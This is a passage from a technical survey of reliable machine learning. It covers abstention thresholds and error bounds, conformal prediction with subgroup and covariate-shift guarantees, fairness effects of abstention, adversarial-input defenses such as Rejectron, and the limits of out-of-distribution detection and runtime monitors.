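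A second model can check the first model's answer. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defends its answer as a list of claims, and the checker challenges the weakest of them. The system gives the answer only if the checker accepts it and the first model never changed it. The next table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 graduate-level science questions, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the checker.

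| Condition for answering | Coverage | Answers that were right | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 77% | 84.2% | about 3 |
| Checker accepts after at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | about 6 |
| Eight samples all agree | 72% | 91.5% | 8 |
| Samples agree and checker accepts | 54% | 96.3% | not reported |

Agreement gave higher coverage and accuracy than the stricter checker, but used about two more calls. The checker seems most useful when combined with agreement, because it rejected 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed. The combination gave 107 answers with 4 errors. The exact 95% upper bound on its error rate is just over 8%, so this test is too small to support a 5% target.

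The same pair of models did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Only 15% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 22% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the checker challenged answers it could partly assess and accepted those it couldn't. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro checking, 59% of accepted answers were right, compared with 31% of the others. A score that works on one set of questions can therefore favor wrong answers on another, so the calibration questions need to be as hard as those the system will be given.

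### Why selective classifiers fall short of the ideal

If a model is right on 80% of inputs and its confidence score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, it could answer that 80% without error. If it answered 90%, some answers would be wrong, and its accuracy would be 0.8/0.9, or 89%. In general, if the model's overall accuracy is a, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is higher.

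*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the selective classification gap as the difference between ideal and actual accuracy. It bounds this gap by a sum of five terms, each with its own remedies.

| Source of the gap | How it arises | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Some inputs are ambiguous or have unreliable labels | Repeated labelling, though real ambiguity remains |
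| Limited model | The model cannot represent the best possible rule | A larger model, or training it to imitate a stronger one |
| Poor ranking | Some wrong answers score higher than right ones | Several models combined, or a score learned from internal representations |
| Limited data | Measured error rates vary by chance | More held-out examples |
| Training and conditions | Training stops short of the best result, or inputs change after it | Better training, or adaptation to the new inputs |

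The terms can affect one another, so they don't divide the gap into exact shares. For example, a larger model often also ranks its answers better.

Developers often rescale scores so that answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time, but this does little to reduce the ranking term because it leaves the answers in nearly the same order. If rescaling turns scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 into 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, for example, the order is the same, so the system gives the same answers at any chosen coverage. *Temperature scaling*, the most widely used method, can change the order slightly. In Rabanser and Papernot's image tests, it made the scores match accuracy better but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed the order.

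Rabanser and Papernot found similar patterns in language models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap over all levels of coverage was 10.7 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 8.2 for one with 12 billion. For the smaller model, the gap was 1.8 points on the quarter of questions rated easiest and 31.6 on the quarter rated noisiest. They attribute this difference to noise, but the noisiest questions may also be harder for a small model, so some of the difference may come from the model's limits.

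More calibration data helps only with the fourth term. With 120 errors in 4,000 answers instead of 12 in 400, the 95% bound would fall from 4.8% to about 3.5%. The developer might then be able to choose a slightly more lenient threshold, but no amount of calibration data can reliably bring the bound below the true error rate. Answering many more questions at the same risk requires a more accurate model or a score that ranks its answers better.

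## When the bound fails: subgroups, changed conditions and hostile inputs

An error bound from a calibration set is usually a *marginal guarantee*, meaning it holds on average over all inputs from one source. A system can meet the bound and still fail badly on some group of inputs. The bound also stops applying if the mix of inputs changes or if someone picks inputs to cause errors.

### A correct bound with a failing group

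In the earlier example, a system answered 400 of 1,000 calibration questions and got 12 wrong, which put the 95% upper bound on its error rate at 4.8%. Suppose these were medical questions and 20 of the 400 answers concerned children.

| Group | Answers | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 380 | 4 | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Children | 20 | 8 | 40% | 61% |
| All | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% |

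The 4.8% bound is still correct because it applies only to all the answers taken together. A system could meet a 5% target even if a group that receives 5% of the answers got only wrong ones, as long as everyone else's were right.

Barber, Candès and colleagues make the same point with a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). A doctor gives each patient a range for how much a drug should lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. A patient would prefer a *conditional guarantee*, which holds for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

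### Why no method can cover every single input

Conformal prediction can produce the doctor's ranges with a marginal guarantee. The developer measures a model's errors on 99 calibration patients and takes the 95th smallest, say 6 mmHg. A range of 6 mmHg on either side of the prediction will contain a new patient's result at least 95% of the time, because the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. The guarantee assumes only that the new patient comes from the same source as the others, and nothing about how the drug works.

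Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that a conditional guarantee is impossible on the same terms, unless the ranges are useless. The reason is roughly as follows:

1. Take one patient, described by exact measurements. The calibration set almost certainly contains nobody with the same ones.
2. Imagine a tiny group of people very close to this patient whose blood pressure rises by 50 mmHg instead of falling. If they are one in a million, 1,000 calibration patients have a 99.9% chance of including none of them.
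3. The calibration data therefore look the same whether or not the group exists, and the method gives the same range in both cases.
4. The guarantee has to hold in both cases, so the range must almost always include a rise of 50. The same argument works for every other result.

The range therefore has infinite expected length at almost every input. The only exceptions are inputs that recur exactly, such as a form with a few tick boxes. A method could meet the guarantee by returning every possible number 95% of the time and an empty range otherwise, but its output would be useless. By the same argument, a system that can abstain could never safely answer if it had to keep its error rate below 5% at every input with no assumptions.

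Assuming that similar patients respond similarly removes the problem in step 2. Methods based on this assumption can approach a conditional guarantee as the data grow, but only to the extent that the assumption holds.

A more modest aim is a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Barber and colleagues showed that this also cannot be achieved in any useful form. If the ranges miss 5% of patients, those patients and an equal number of others form a group that makes up 10% of the population, and half of that group's ranges are wrong. Without assumptions, nobody can rule out that some combination of measurements identifies such a group. To bring the group's failure rate down to 5%, the method has to miss at most 0.5% of patients overall, and no method can do meaningfully better than that. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, 99.5% ranges are 43% wider than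 95% ranges. They are wider still if large errors are more common, or if the guarantee must cover smaller groups.

### Calibrating for named groups and chosen shifts

These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible group, but developers can still get guarantees for groups they name in advance. The simplest way is to calibrate each group separately, which works if the groups don't overlap.

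Each group then needs its own data. A 95% range requires at least 19 calibration patients per group, because the formula returns an infinite range with fewer. The minimum of 59 answers for an abstention threshold with a 5% error limit also applies to each group, so the 20 answers about children would be too few even if they were all correct. If a group receives 1% of the answers, a random sample needs about 5,900 answers to include 59 from that group.

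A patient may belong to several groups at once, such as women, diabetics and people over 70. Barber and colleagues handle this by giving each patient the widest range that any of their groups requires. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead let the width vary with the patient's properties. They fit it by quantile regression, which here estimates the 95th percentile of the model's error from those properties. The new patient goes into the fit along with the calibration patients, and the method tries out each possible value of the new patient's error. For ranges with a target of 1 − α, the probability that the range is right in a group G is then between

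1 − α and 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × P(G)),

where n is the number of calibration patients and P(G) is the group's share of the population. The lower limit always holds, and the upper one needs only a mild technical condition. With 20 groups, 10,000 calibration patients and a group that makes up 10% of the population, a 95% range is right between 95% and 97% of the time. With only 1,000 patients, the upper limit is above 100%, so the ranges could be much wider than necessary.

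The same method covers changes in the mix of patients. Looking only at one group is a simple change of this kind, since it removes everyone outside the group. A developer could also ask for a guarantee that holds for every mix made by multiplying the number of patients of each age by a + b × age, for any a and b that keep this factor from going negative. The developer then doesn't need to know which of these mixes will occur.

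A larger family of changes needs more data. If the regression has more parameters than there are calibration patients, it can fit every point exactly, and the range again becomes infinite. For very large families, Gibbs and colleagues limit the regression with a penalty and give up the exact guarantee. They instead estimate how often the ranges will be right under each change, so the developer can at least see which changes make the target unattainable.

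All these guarantees are averages over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, so any one set could do slightly worse.

### When abstention widens the gap

Abstaining on uncertain inputs usually raises average accuracy, but it can make results worse for a group the model already handles poorly. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five image and text datasets in which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In one dataset of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube to treat it. A model can learn to recognise the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one. These patients most need the diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet.

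Average accuracy rose with abstention in all five datasets. On photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the weakest group fell as the model abstained more. In three other datasets, including the X-rays, the weakest group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In the fifth, a language task, abstaining on half of all inputs raised the weakest group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. But the next weakest group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

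To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each answer a *margin*, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold of 1 removes every answer with a margin between −1 and 1. Suppose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −0.5 for a weak group that makes up 10% of inputs and at 1 for the rest.

| | Weak group | Other inputs | All inputs |
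|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 31% | 84% | 79% |
| Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | 18% | 96% | 90% |
| Share answered | 38% | 52% | 51% |

Most of the weak group's confident answers are wrong, so removing the unsure ones lowers its accuracy. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric curves with a property that bell curves have, a stricter threshold steadily raises a group's accuracy if it is above 50% without abstention, and steadily lowers it if it is below 50%. Lopsided curves can produce the mixed pattern in the X-rays, where the weakest group started above 50%.

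A group with accuracy above 50% can still fall further behind the others. Jones and colleagues compared each system with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random. The real systems did worse on the weakest group than the imaginary ones. Their theory suggests that the larger the original gap between groups, the harder it is for a real system to match the imaginary one.

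Separate calibration would expose the problem in the table but not solve it, because no threshold brings the weak group's error rate down to 5%. The system would have to refuse the whole group. Improving the model is more useful. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group. Their method requires group labels during training, which developers often don't have.

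Later work also looks at who gets refused. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so they abstain on them more often. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve. Yin and colleagues (2024) developed algorithms that balance abstentions across groups, but according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), such methods usually check only broad groups and can miss differences within them. The method proposed in the 2026 paper uses data from broader groups to decide about small ones, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer. This should reduce refusals for small groups, but could give them wrong answers if they differ from the broader groups.

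### Reweighting when the mix of inputs changes

Suppose that the medical system moves to a new hospital, where 30% of its answers concern children instead of 5%. If its error rates within each group stay the same, its overall error rate becomes

0.7 × 1.1% + 0.3 × 40% ≈ 12.7%.

Statisticians call this a *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input does not.

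If the developer knows how the mix has changed, the old calibration set can still be useful. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration example by the likelihood ratio

w(x) = probability of x in the new mix / probability of x in the old mix.

Here each answer about a child gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each answer about an adult gets 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74. The weighted errors add up to 8 × 6 + 4 × 0.74 ≈ 51 out of a weighted total of 400, which gives the correct error rate, 12.7%, without new labels.

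The estimate is less reliable than before because it depends heavily on 20 answers. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which gives about 173 instead of 400. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this loss and notes that developers can estimate an unknown ratio from data. They need only unlabelled inputs from the new hospital, but any error in the estimated ratio weakens the guarantee.

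Reweighting can't replace missing data. Suppose children made up only 0.1% of the old mix, and the 400 calibration examples happen to include none. The reweighted error rate then reflects only adults' errors and stays near 1%, with no sign that anything is wrong.

Weighted conformal ranges do give a warning. *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) sets out the formula, which adds the new patient to the list with an infinite error and the patient's own weight. A child's weight would be 0.30/0.001 = 300, while the 400 adults would have a total weight of about 280, so the infinite error would carry 52% of the weight. Anything above 5% makes a 95% range infinite. An infinite range would give the doctor no information about this child, but at least it wouldn't be misleading. If the old mix had no children, the ratio would be undefined.

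Reweighting also fails if the right answers change, for instance because a new drug replaces the old treatment. The developer then needs new labelled examples.

### Scores that hold up better under shift

Reweighting changes the threshold or the bound. Another option is to find a confidence score that keeps ranking right answers above wrong ones when conditions change. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It implies that the best possible score is

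s(x) = p_right(x) / p_wrong(x),

where p_right describes how the inputs that the model gets right are distributed, and p_wrong describes those it gets wrong. Of all rules that reject a given share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones. The ratio compares right with wrong answers, whereas the weights above compare new with old inputs.

Nobody knows these distributions exactly, so Heng and Soh approximate the ratio by measuring whether an input's internal representation is closer to training examples the model got right or to ones it got wrong. They combine this measure with a score based on the model's outputs. The next table gives the error rate among answered inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage. The two image columns also average over test sets that include sketches, corrupted pictures and other changed images.

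| Score | Images, CLIP model | Images, EVA model | Shifted product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 8.4% | 5.4% | 13.9% |
| Gap between the top two raw scores | 5.7% | 4.1% | 14.1% |
| Best combination with distances | 5.0% | 3.9% | 13.6% |

Most of the gain on images comes from the gap between the top two raw scores, which takes no extra data. Adding distances helps a little more, and on text the gain is very small. The best combination was different in each column, so a developer would need labelled examples to choose one, as well as to use the distances. With about one labelled image per category, the combined score was no better than the gap alone on ordinary photographs.

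A better score doesn't restore the error bound, so the developer still has to recalibrate the threshold for the new conditions.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary who finds one input that the system answers confidently but wrongly can send it repeatedly, pushing the error rate among answered inputs toward 100%. No bound based on past inputs can prevent this, but some guarantees hold for any inputs if the developer assumes something about the correct rule instead.

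*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class and that the training labels contain no mistakes. The learner answers on a new input only if all the rules in the class that fit every training example give the same answer, and otherwise it abstains. That shared answer must be right, because the correct rule is one of them.

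Suppose a drug is safe up to some unknown dose and unsafe above it. In the training data, 10 mg is safe and 14 mg is unsafe. The cutoff must lie between the two, so the learner can answer correctly for any dose of 10 mg or less, or 14 mg or more, and abstains in between. It can even answer for 500 mg, although it has no data near that dose. The guarantee depends on there being a single cutoff.

Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee correct answers on a larger region under these assumptions. They also gave a radius within which an adversary's changes to an input can't make the answer wrong. This guarantee is stronger than the certificates described earlier, which show only that an answer won't change.

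How often the learner abstains depends on how much the rules that fit the training data disagree on the new inputs. For simple rules, such as a straight line between two classes, the disagreement shrinks as training data grow. But a large neural network can usually fit the same training data while giving either answer on a new input, so the learner would probably abstain almost everywhere. Balcan and colleagues list an efficient version for neural networks as an open problem. If the training labels may contain mistakes, the learner also has to consider rules that fit the data imperfectly, so it abstains more often.

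*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that abstains less by allowing a few errors. It also assumes a fixed correct rule from a known class, but it needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer. The algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier, then searches for another rule that agrees with it on the training data but disagrees on many of the test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until no rule disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch.

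If the classifier were wrong on more than that share of the remaining inputs, the correct rule would be such a rival, and the search would have found it. The adversary therefore can't succeed by repeating one mistake, because thousands of copies add up to a large disagreement.

With n training examples and n test inputs, the guarantee limits two shares to about

√((2d/n) × log₂(2n)).

The first is the share of the batch that gets a wrong answer, and the second is the share of unaltered inputs that Rejectron refuses. Here d is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the limit is about 6%. If d is in the millions, a million examples would give a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

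Total abstentions can be much higher than this limit, because Rejectron may also refuse every altered input. If the adversary changes 30% of the batch, Rejectron may refuse up to 36%. The error limit is a share of the whole batch, so if Rejectron refused 90% of the inputs, a 6% limit would allow up to 60% of its answers to be wrong.

Noisy labels weaken the guarantee. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and refusals both stay below about 3.5%.

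Goldwasser and colleagues also tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. This version trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects those that clearly come from the test batch. For the adversarial test, they found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and added 3,000 almost identical copies of each to a test batch. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% in the adversarial test. Half of that batch was ordinary letters, so the 77% presumably refers only to the copies. At a suitable threshold, the simplified version had a low error rate and refused few ordinary letters. It also worked when the new inputs were capital letters instead of an attack, though SelectiveNet did well there too, with an error rate of 0.81%.

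Goldwasser and colleagues caution against using such methods as a substitute for representative data. Their example is commercial systems that judged gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. Refusing to classify those faces would have avoided many errors but also denied the service to the people it already served worst.

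## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Reweighting and recalibration help only once somebody knows that the inputs have changed. A monitor can check for this one input at a time by flagging those that are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data used to train or test the model. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, and monitors can also track things other than how familiar an input is.

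### Operating conditions, training data and signs of error

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they check. A *conditions monitor* checks whether the written operating conditions hold, often with separate sensors. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, for example, feed live measurements of rain, fog and light into a statistical model that estimates how likely a parking car's object detector is to work correctly. A *data monitor* compares the input with the training data. An *error monitor* checks the model's internal values or output for signs that this answer is wrong.

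Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for the runway detector described earlier. They trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The conditions monitor checks six numbers, including the aircraft's distance from the runway and its roll. The data monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training set. The error monitor stores the ranges of values in one of the network's last layers during correct detections, and rejects an image whose values fall outside them.

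The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. In the table, the first three columns of figures are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs stopped | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs rejected | Alarms on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Data | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
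| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give 20% in the last column, so the conditions and data monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors. All three together stopped nearly half of the wrong outputs, but they rejected 41% of the images. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many inputs for safety-critical use.

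The data monitor did better on images corrupted with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The data monitor rejected every image, while the error monitor caught 6% of the wrong outputs. But the data monitor also rejected 99.8% of images with the mildest noise, although the detector was right on 68% of them. With a medium amount of one kind of blur, the data monitor caught fewer than one in six of the wrong outputs.

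### How the main OOD scores work

Most OOD methods give each input a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest is the *maximum softmax probability*. A classifier computes a raw score fₖ for each class k and turns these scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K)).

The monitor flags the input if the largest probability is low. With raw scores of 5, 2 and 1, the largest probability is 94%.

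Raw scores of 1, −2 and −3 also give 94%, because only the differences between them matter. The *energy* score keeps the information that this loses:

E = −log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K)).

The energy is −5.07 for the first input and −1.07 for the second. Inputs with higher energy count as less familiar, so a monitor could accept the first and flag the second.

Other methods measure distance between *features*, the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. For each class c, the developer computes the average features μ_c of the training examples, along with a matrix Σ that describes how features normally vary together. An input with features h gets the score

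D = smallest value of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) over all classes c.

This *Mahalanobis* score measures distance in units of normal variation. Suppose one feature usually varies by about 1 and another, independently, by about 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first feature and 25 in the second. Nearest-neighbour methods instead measure the distance to the closest training examples.

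A *likelihood* score is a separate model's estimate of how probable an input is under the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows why even a perfect estimate can mislead. In its example, familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred at 0, and unfamiliar ones are drawn from a bell curve centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers 1.5 and −1.5 are equally probable under the familiar curve, so they get the same likelihood score. But 1.5 is 2.7 times as probable under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, while −1.5 is about 150 times less probable. Judging well whether an input is unfamiliar requires the ratio of these two probabilities, and the training data provide only the probability under the familiar curve.

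### Near and far inputs

*Far* OOD inputs differ obviously from the training data, while *near* ones resemble it. For a classifier trained on photographs of animals, a handwritten digit is far OOD, and a photograph of a species missing from its categories is near OOD. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares methods on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each score missed for an ImageNet classifier, with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images by mistake.

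| Score | Far images missed | Near images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51% | 66% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63% | 85% |
| Nearest neighbours | 34% | 71% |
| Bounding boxes | 22% | 66% |
| SCALE | 17% | 60% |

SCALE adjusts the network's internal values, and developers typically combine it with the energy score. The bounding-box method, which the paper introduces, stores the ranges of internal values for clusters of similar training images and counts how many of a new image's values fall outside those ranges. Both catch most far images, but every score in the table misses most near ones. Models that connect images with text have the same difficulty. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 18% of images in a far test set and 61% in a near one.

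Changes that improve detection of far images can worsen detection of near ones. A network's earlier layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, which help to identify far images but are much the same in near images as in familiar ones. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, adding information from earlier layers to the bounding-box method raised its AUROC on far images from 0.83 to 0.90, but lowered it on near images from 0.80 to 0.77. (Here AUROC compares unfamiliar images with familiar ones, not wrong answers with right ones.) *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a change to the softmax score, with large gains on far images and a consistent loss on one of the near sets.

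Choosing a detector in advance is also difficult. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same design but different training. No detector was best throughout. On average, detection improved as classification accuracy rose to 76%, the standard network's level, and then declined slightly. Some training methods that raise accuracy also narrow the range of the network's raw scores, so the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. A team that retrains its classifier therefore needs to test the detector again, even if the classifier has improved.

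Combining all available detectors doesn't remove the need to choose among them. In *SABRE* (2026), an unweighted combination of nine detectors had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the best single detector. A deployed system could not have identified that detector beforehand.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs come from outside the distribution, and a detector catches 95% of these with a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the 100, but also 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are right. The result depends on how common outside inputs are:

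| Outside inputs per 10,000 | Alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 509 | 2% |
| 100 | 590 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 95% |

Benchmark figures such as AUROC don't show this because they don't depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Each test in *SABRE* used 250 familiar and 250 unfamiliar images, as in the last row. Many real applications seem more likely to resemble the first two rows.

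The detector in this example is also far better than those in the benchmark. With SCALE's result on near images, only about 40 of the 100 outside inputs would trigger an alarm, and only 7% of alarms would be right. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more outside inputs. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the alarms to be right while the detector still caught 95 of the 100.

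The number of alarms can be informative even when single alarms are not. If all 10,000 inputs were familiar and independent, the detector would raise about 500 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 22. A count of 590 is about four standard deviations higher, so an operator could conclude that something had changed without knowing which inputs were responsible. That conclusion requires an accurate estimate of the normal false alarm rate.

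### High confidence far from the data

A neural network can become more confident as its inputs become less like its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this usually happens in networks built from ReLU functions. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. When almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in a single region, where each class's raw score is a straight line in α. The class whose line has the largest slope pulls ahead of the others without limit, so its probability approaches 100%.

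If the two highest lines start from the same point and have slopes of 2 and 1, the class with the steeper line gets a probability of 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10. Rescaling the probabilities only means that α must be larger before the probability gets this close to 100%.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then forced the values back into the valid range. Four ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

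Training can reduce a network's overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. When Hein and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about noise, its average confidence on photographs of house numbers, which it had never seen, fell from 80% to 26%. Its confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble its training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Neither result solves the problem for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data.

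### What no detector can learn

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, no algorithm can always approach the best possible detector as its training data grow. If the same input can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar source, the right decision depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that.

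The problem can remain even if the familiar and unfamiliar sources never overlap. Training examples at 30, 40 and 50 km/h are not enough to determine whether 45 km/h is a familiar speed or one that the system will meet only in some new situation. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the negative result to methods that may use as much data as each case requires. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many combinations of familiar and unfamiliar sources.

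These theorems don't rule out detectors that work under narrower conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones. A detector can then accept exactly those inputs that are within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training data in both content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

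This fits the benchmark results, where detectors do much better on far images. The distance rule may still need an impractical amount of data when each input has many values. Someone must also justify τ, which is hardest for near inputs.

### Scores that answer a different question

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the usual scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A low softmax probability means that the model is unsure which of its labels to give, and a large feature distance means that the input produces unusual internal values.

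Their experiments include cases where the answers differ. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had no reason to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. Conversely, many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is unsure of the label even though the images are familiar. Scores based on uncertainty distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

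Results on text were similar. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96% accurate on its own data, and they gave it sentence pairs from another collection, SNLI. At a 5% false alarm rate, uncertainty scores missed over 95% of these pairs, so flagging pairs at random would have worked just as well.

Combining scores and using larger models helped in some cases, but did not remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, using features from DINOv2, a large image model trained on internet-scale data. Even then, its AUROC was over 5% below the maximum. Real detectors did worse because they have no examples of the unfamiliar images they will receive. Choosing the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by over 10 percentage points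 on average, but the best features for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

### Predicting errors instead

A monitor may not need to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues, as cited by Dario and colleagues, argue that operators usually want to know whether the model is wrong, and that unfamiliarity is at best a rough substitute for this. The brightened photographs described earlier showed that unfamiliarity and error don't always coincide. Guérin and colleagues therefore propose judging a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs.

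With this target, some of Li and colleagues' objections matter much less. Uncertainty about a photograph's label is quite good evidence that the label might be wrong, even though it is poor evidence that the photograph is unfamiliar. Failing to flag the SNLI pairs may also be harmless, since SNLI uses the same three labels as the model's training data and the model may judge many of the pairs correctly. Li and colleagues themselves point out that for mild changes, such as scans from another hospital, developers often want the model to handle the change rather than raise an alarm.

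In the runway experiment, the monitor that predicted errors gave the most useful alarms on ordinary images. But it missed most failures on corrupted images, because the corruption also affected the internal values the monitor relied on.

A data monitor is still worth keeping because its alarm can warn that existing tests and error bounds may not apply, even if the model's answer happens to be right. Dario and colleagues suggest rejecting clearly abnormal inputs first and running the error monitor on the rest. This seems sensible where simple measurements such as brightness can identify abnormal inputs and the fallback can handle false alarms.

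### Models trained on much of the web

What counts as outside the distribution is often unclear for a model trained on much of the web, because the training data cover most subjects and people who deploy the model usually can't inspect them. Krumpl and colleagues tested only networks trained on ImageNet, partly so that the supposedly unfamiliar images would not be in the training data. When Li and colleagues tested DINOv2, they counted anything outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories as outside the distribution, although the model's training data probably included many of the same objects.

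A prompt to a language model can be unfamiliar in several ways. It may concern an event after training or use a language that was rare in the training data. It may resemble ordinary web text but differ from the much smaller set of examples that developers use to teach the model when to refuse, which may be why harmful prompts in Twi produced such a weak refusal signal. Or it may resemble plenty of training data but be of a kind that nobody has tested, such as a very long conversation under a particular company's instructions.

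The probability a model assigns to a text doesn't separate these cases, because the model can give a high probability to a popular misconception and a low one to a correct sentence about a rare disease.

Developers can instead monitor conditions they can define. A conditions monitor can record the language, the length of the conversation and the operator's instructions, then check the map of evidence to see whether the developer has tested that combination.

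For a data monitor, developers can choose a smaller reference set, such as text about the permitted subject. The VALID algorithm described earlier does this with its guide model. It compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same reply, which is closer to the ratio Li and colleagues recommend than a single likelihood is. But it detects off-topic replies, which may still resemble the large model's training data.

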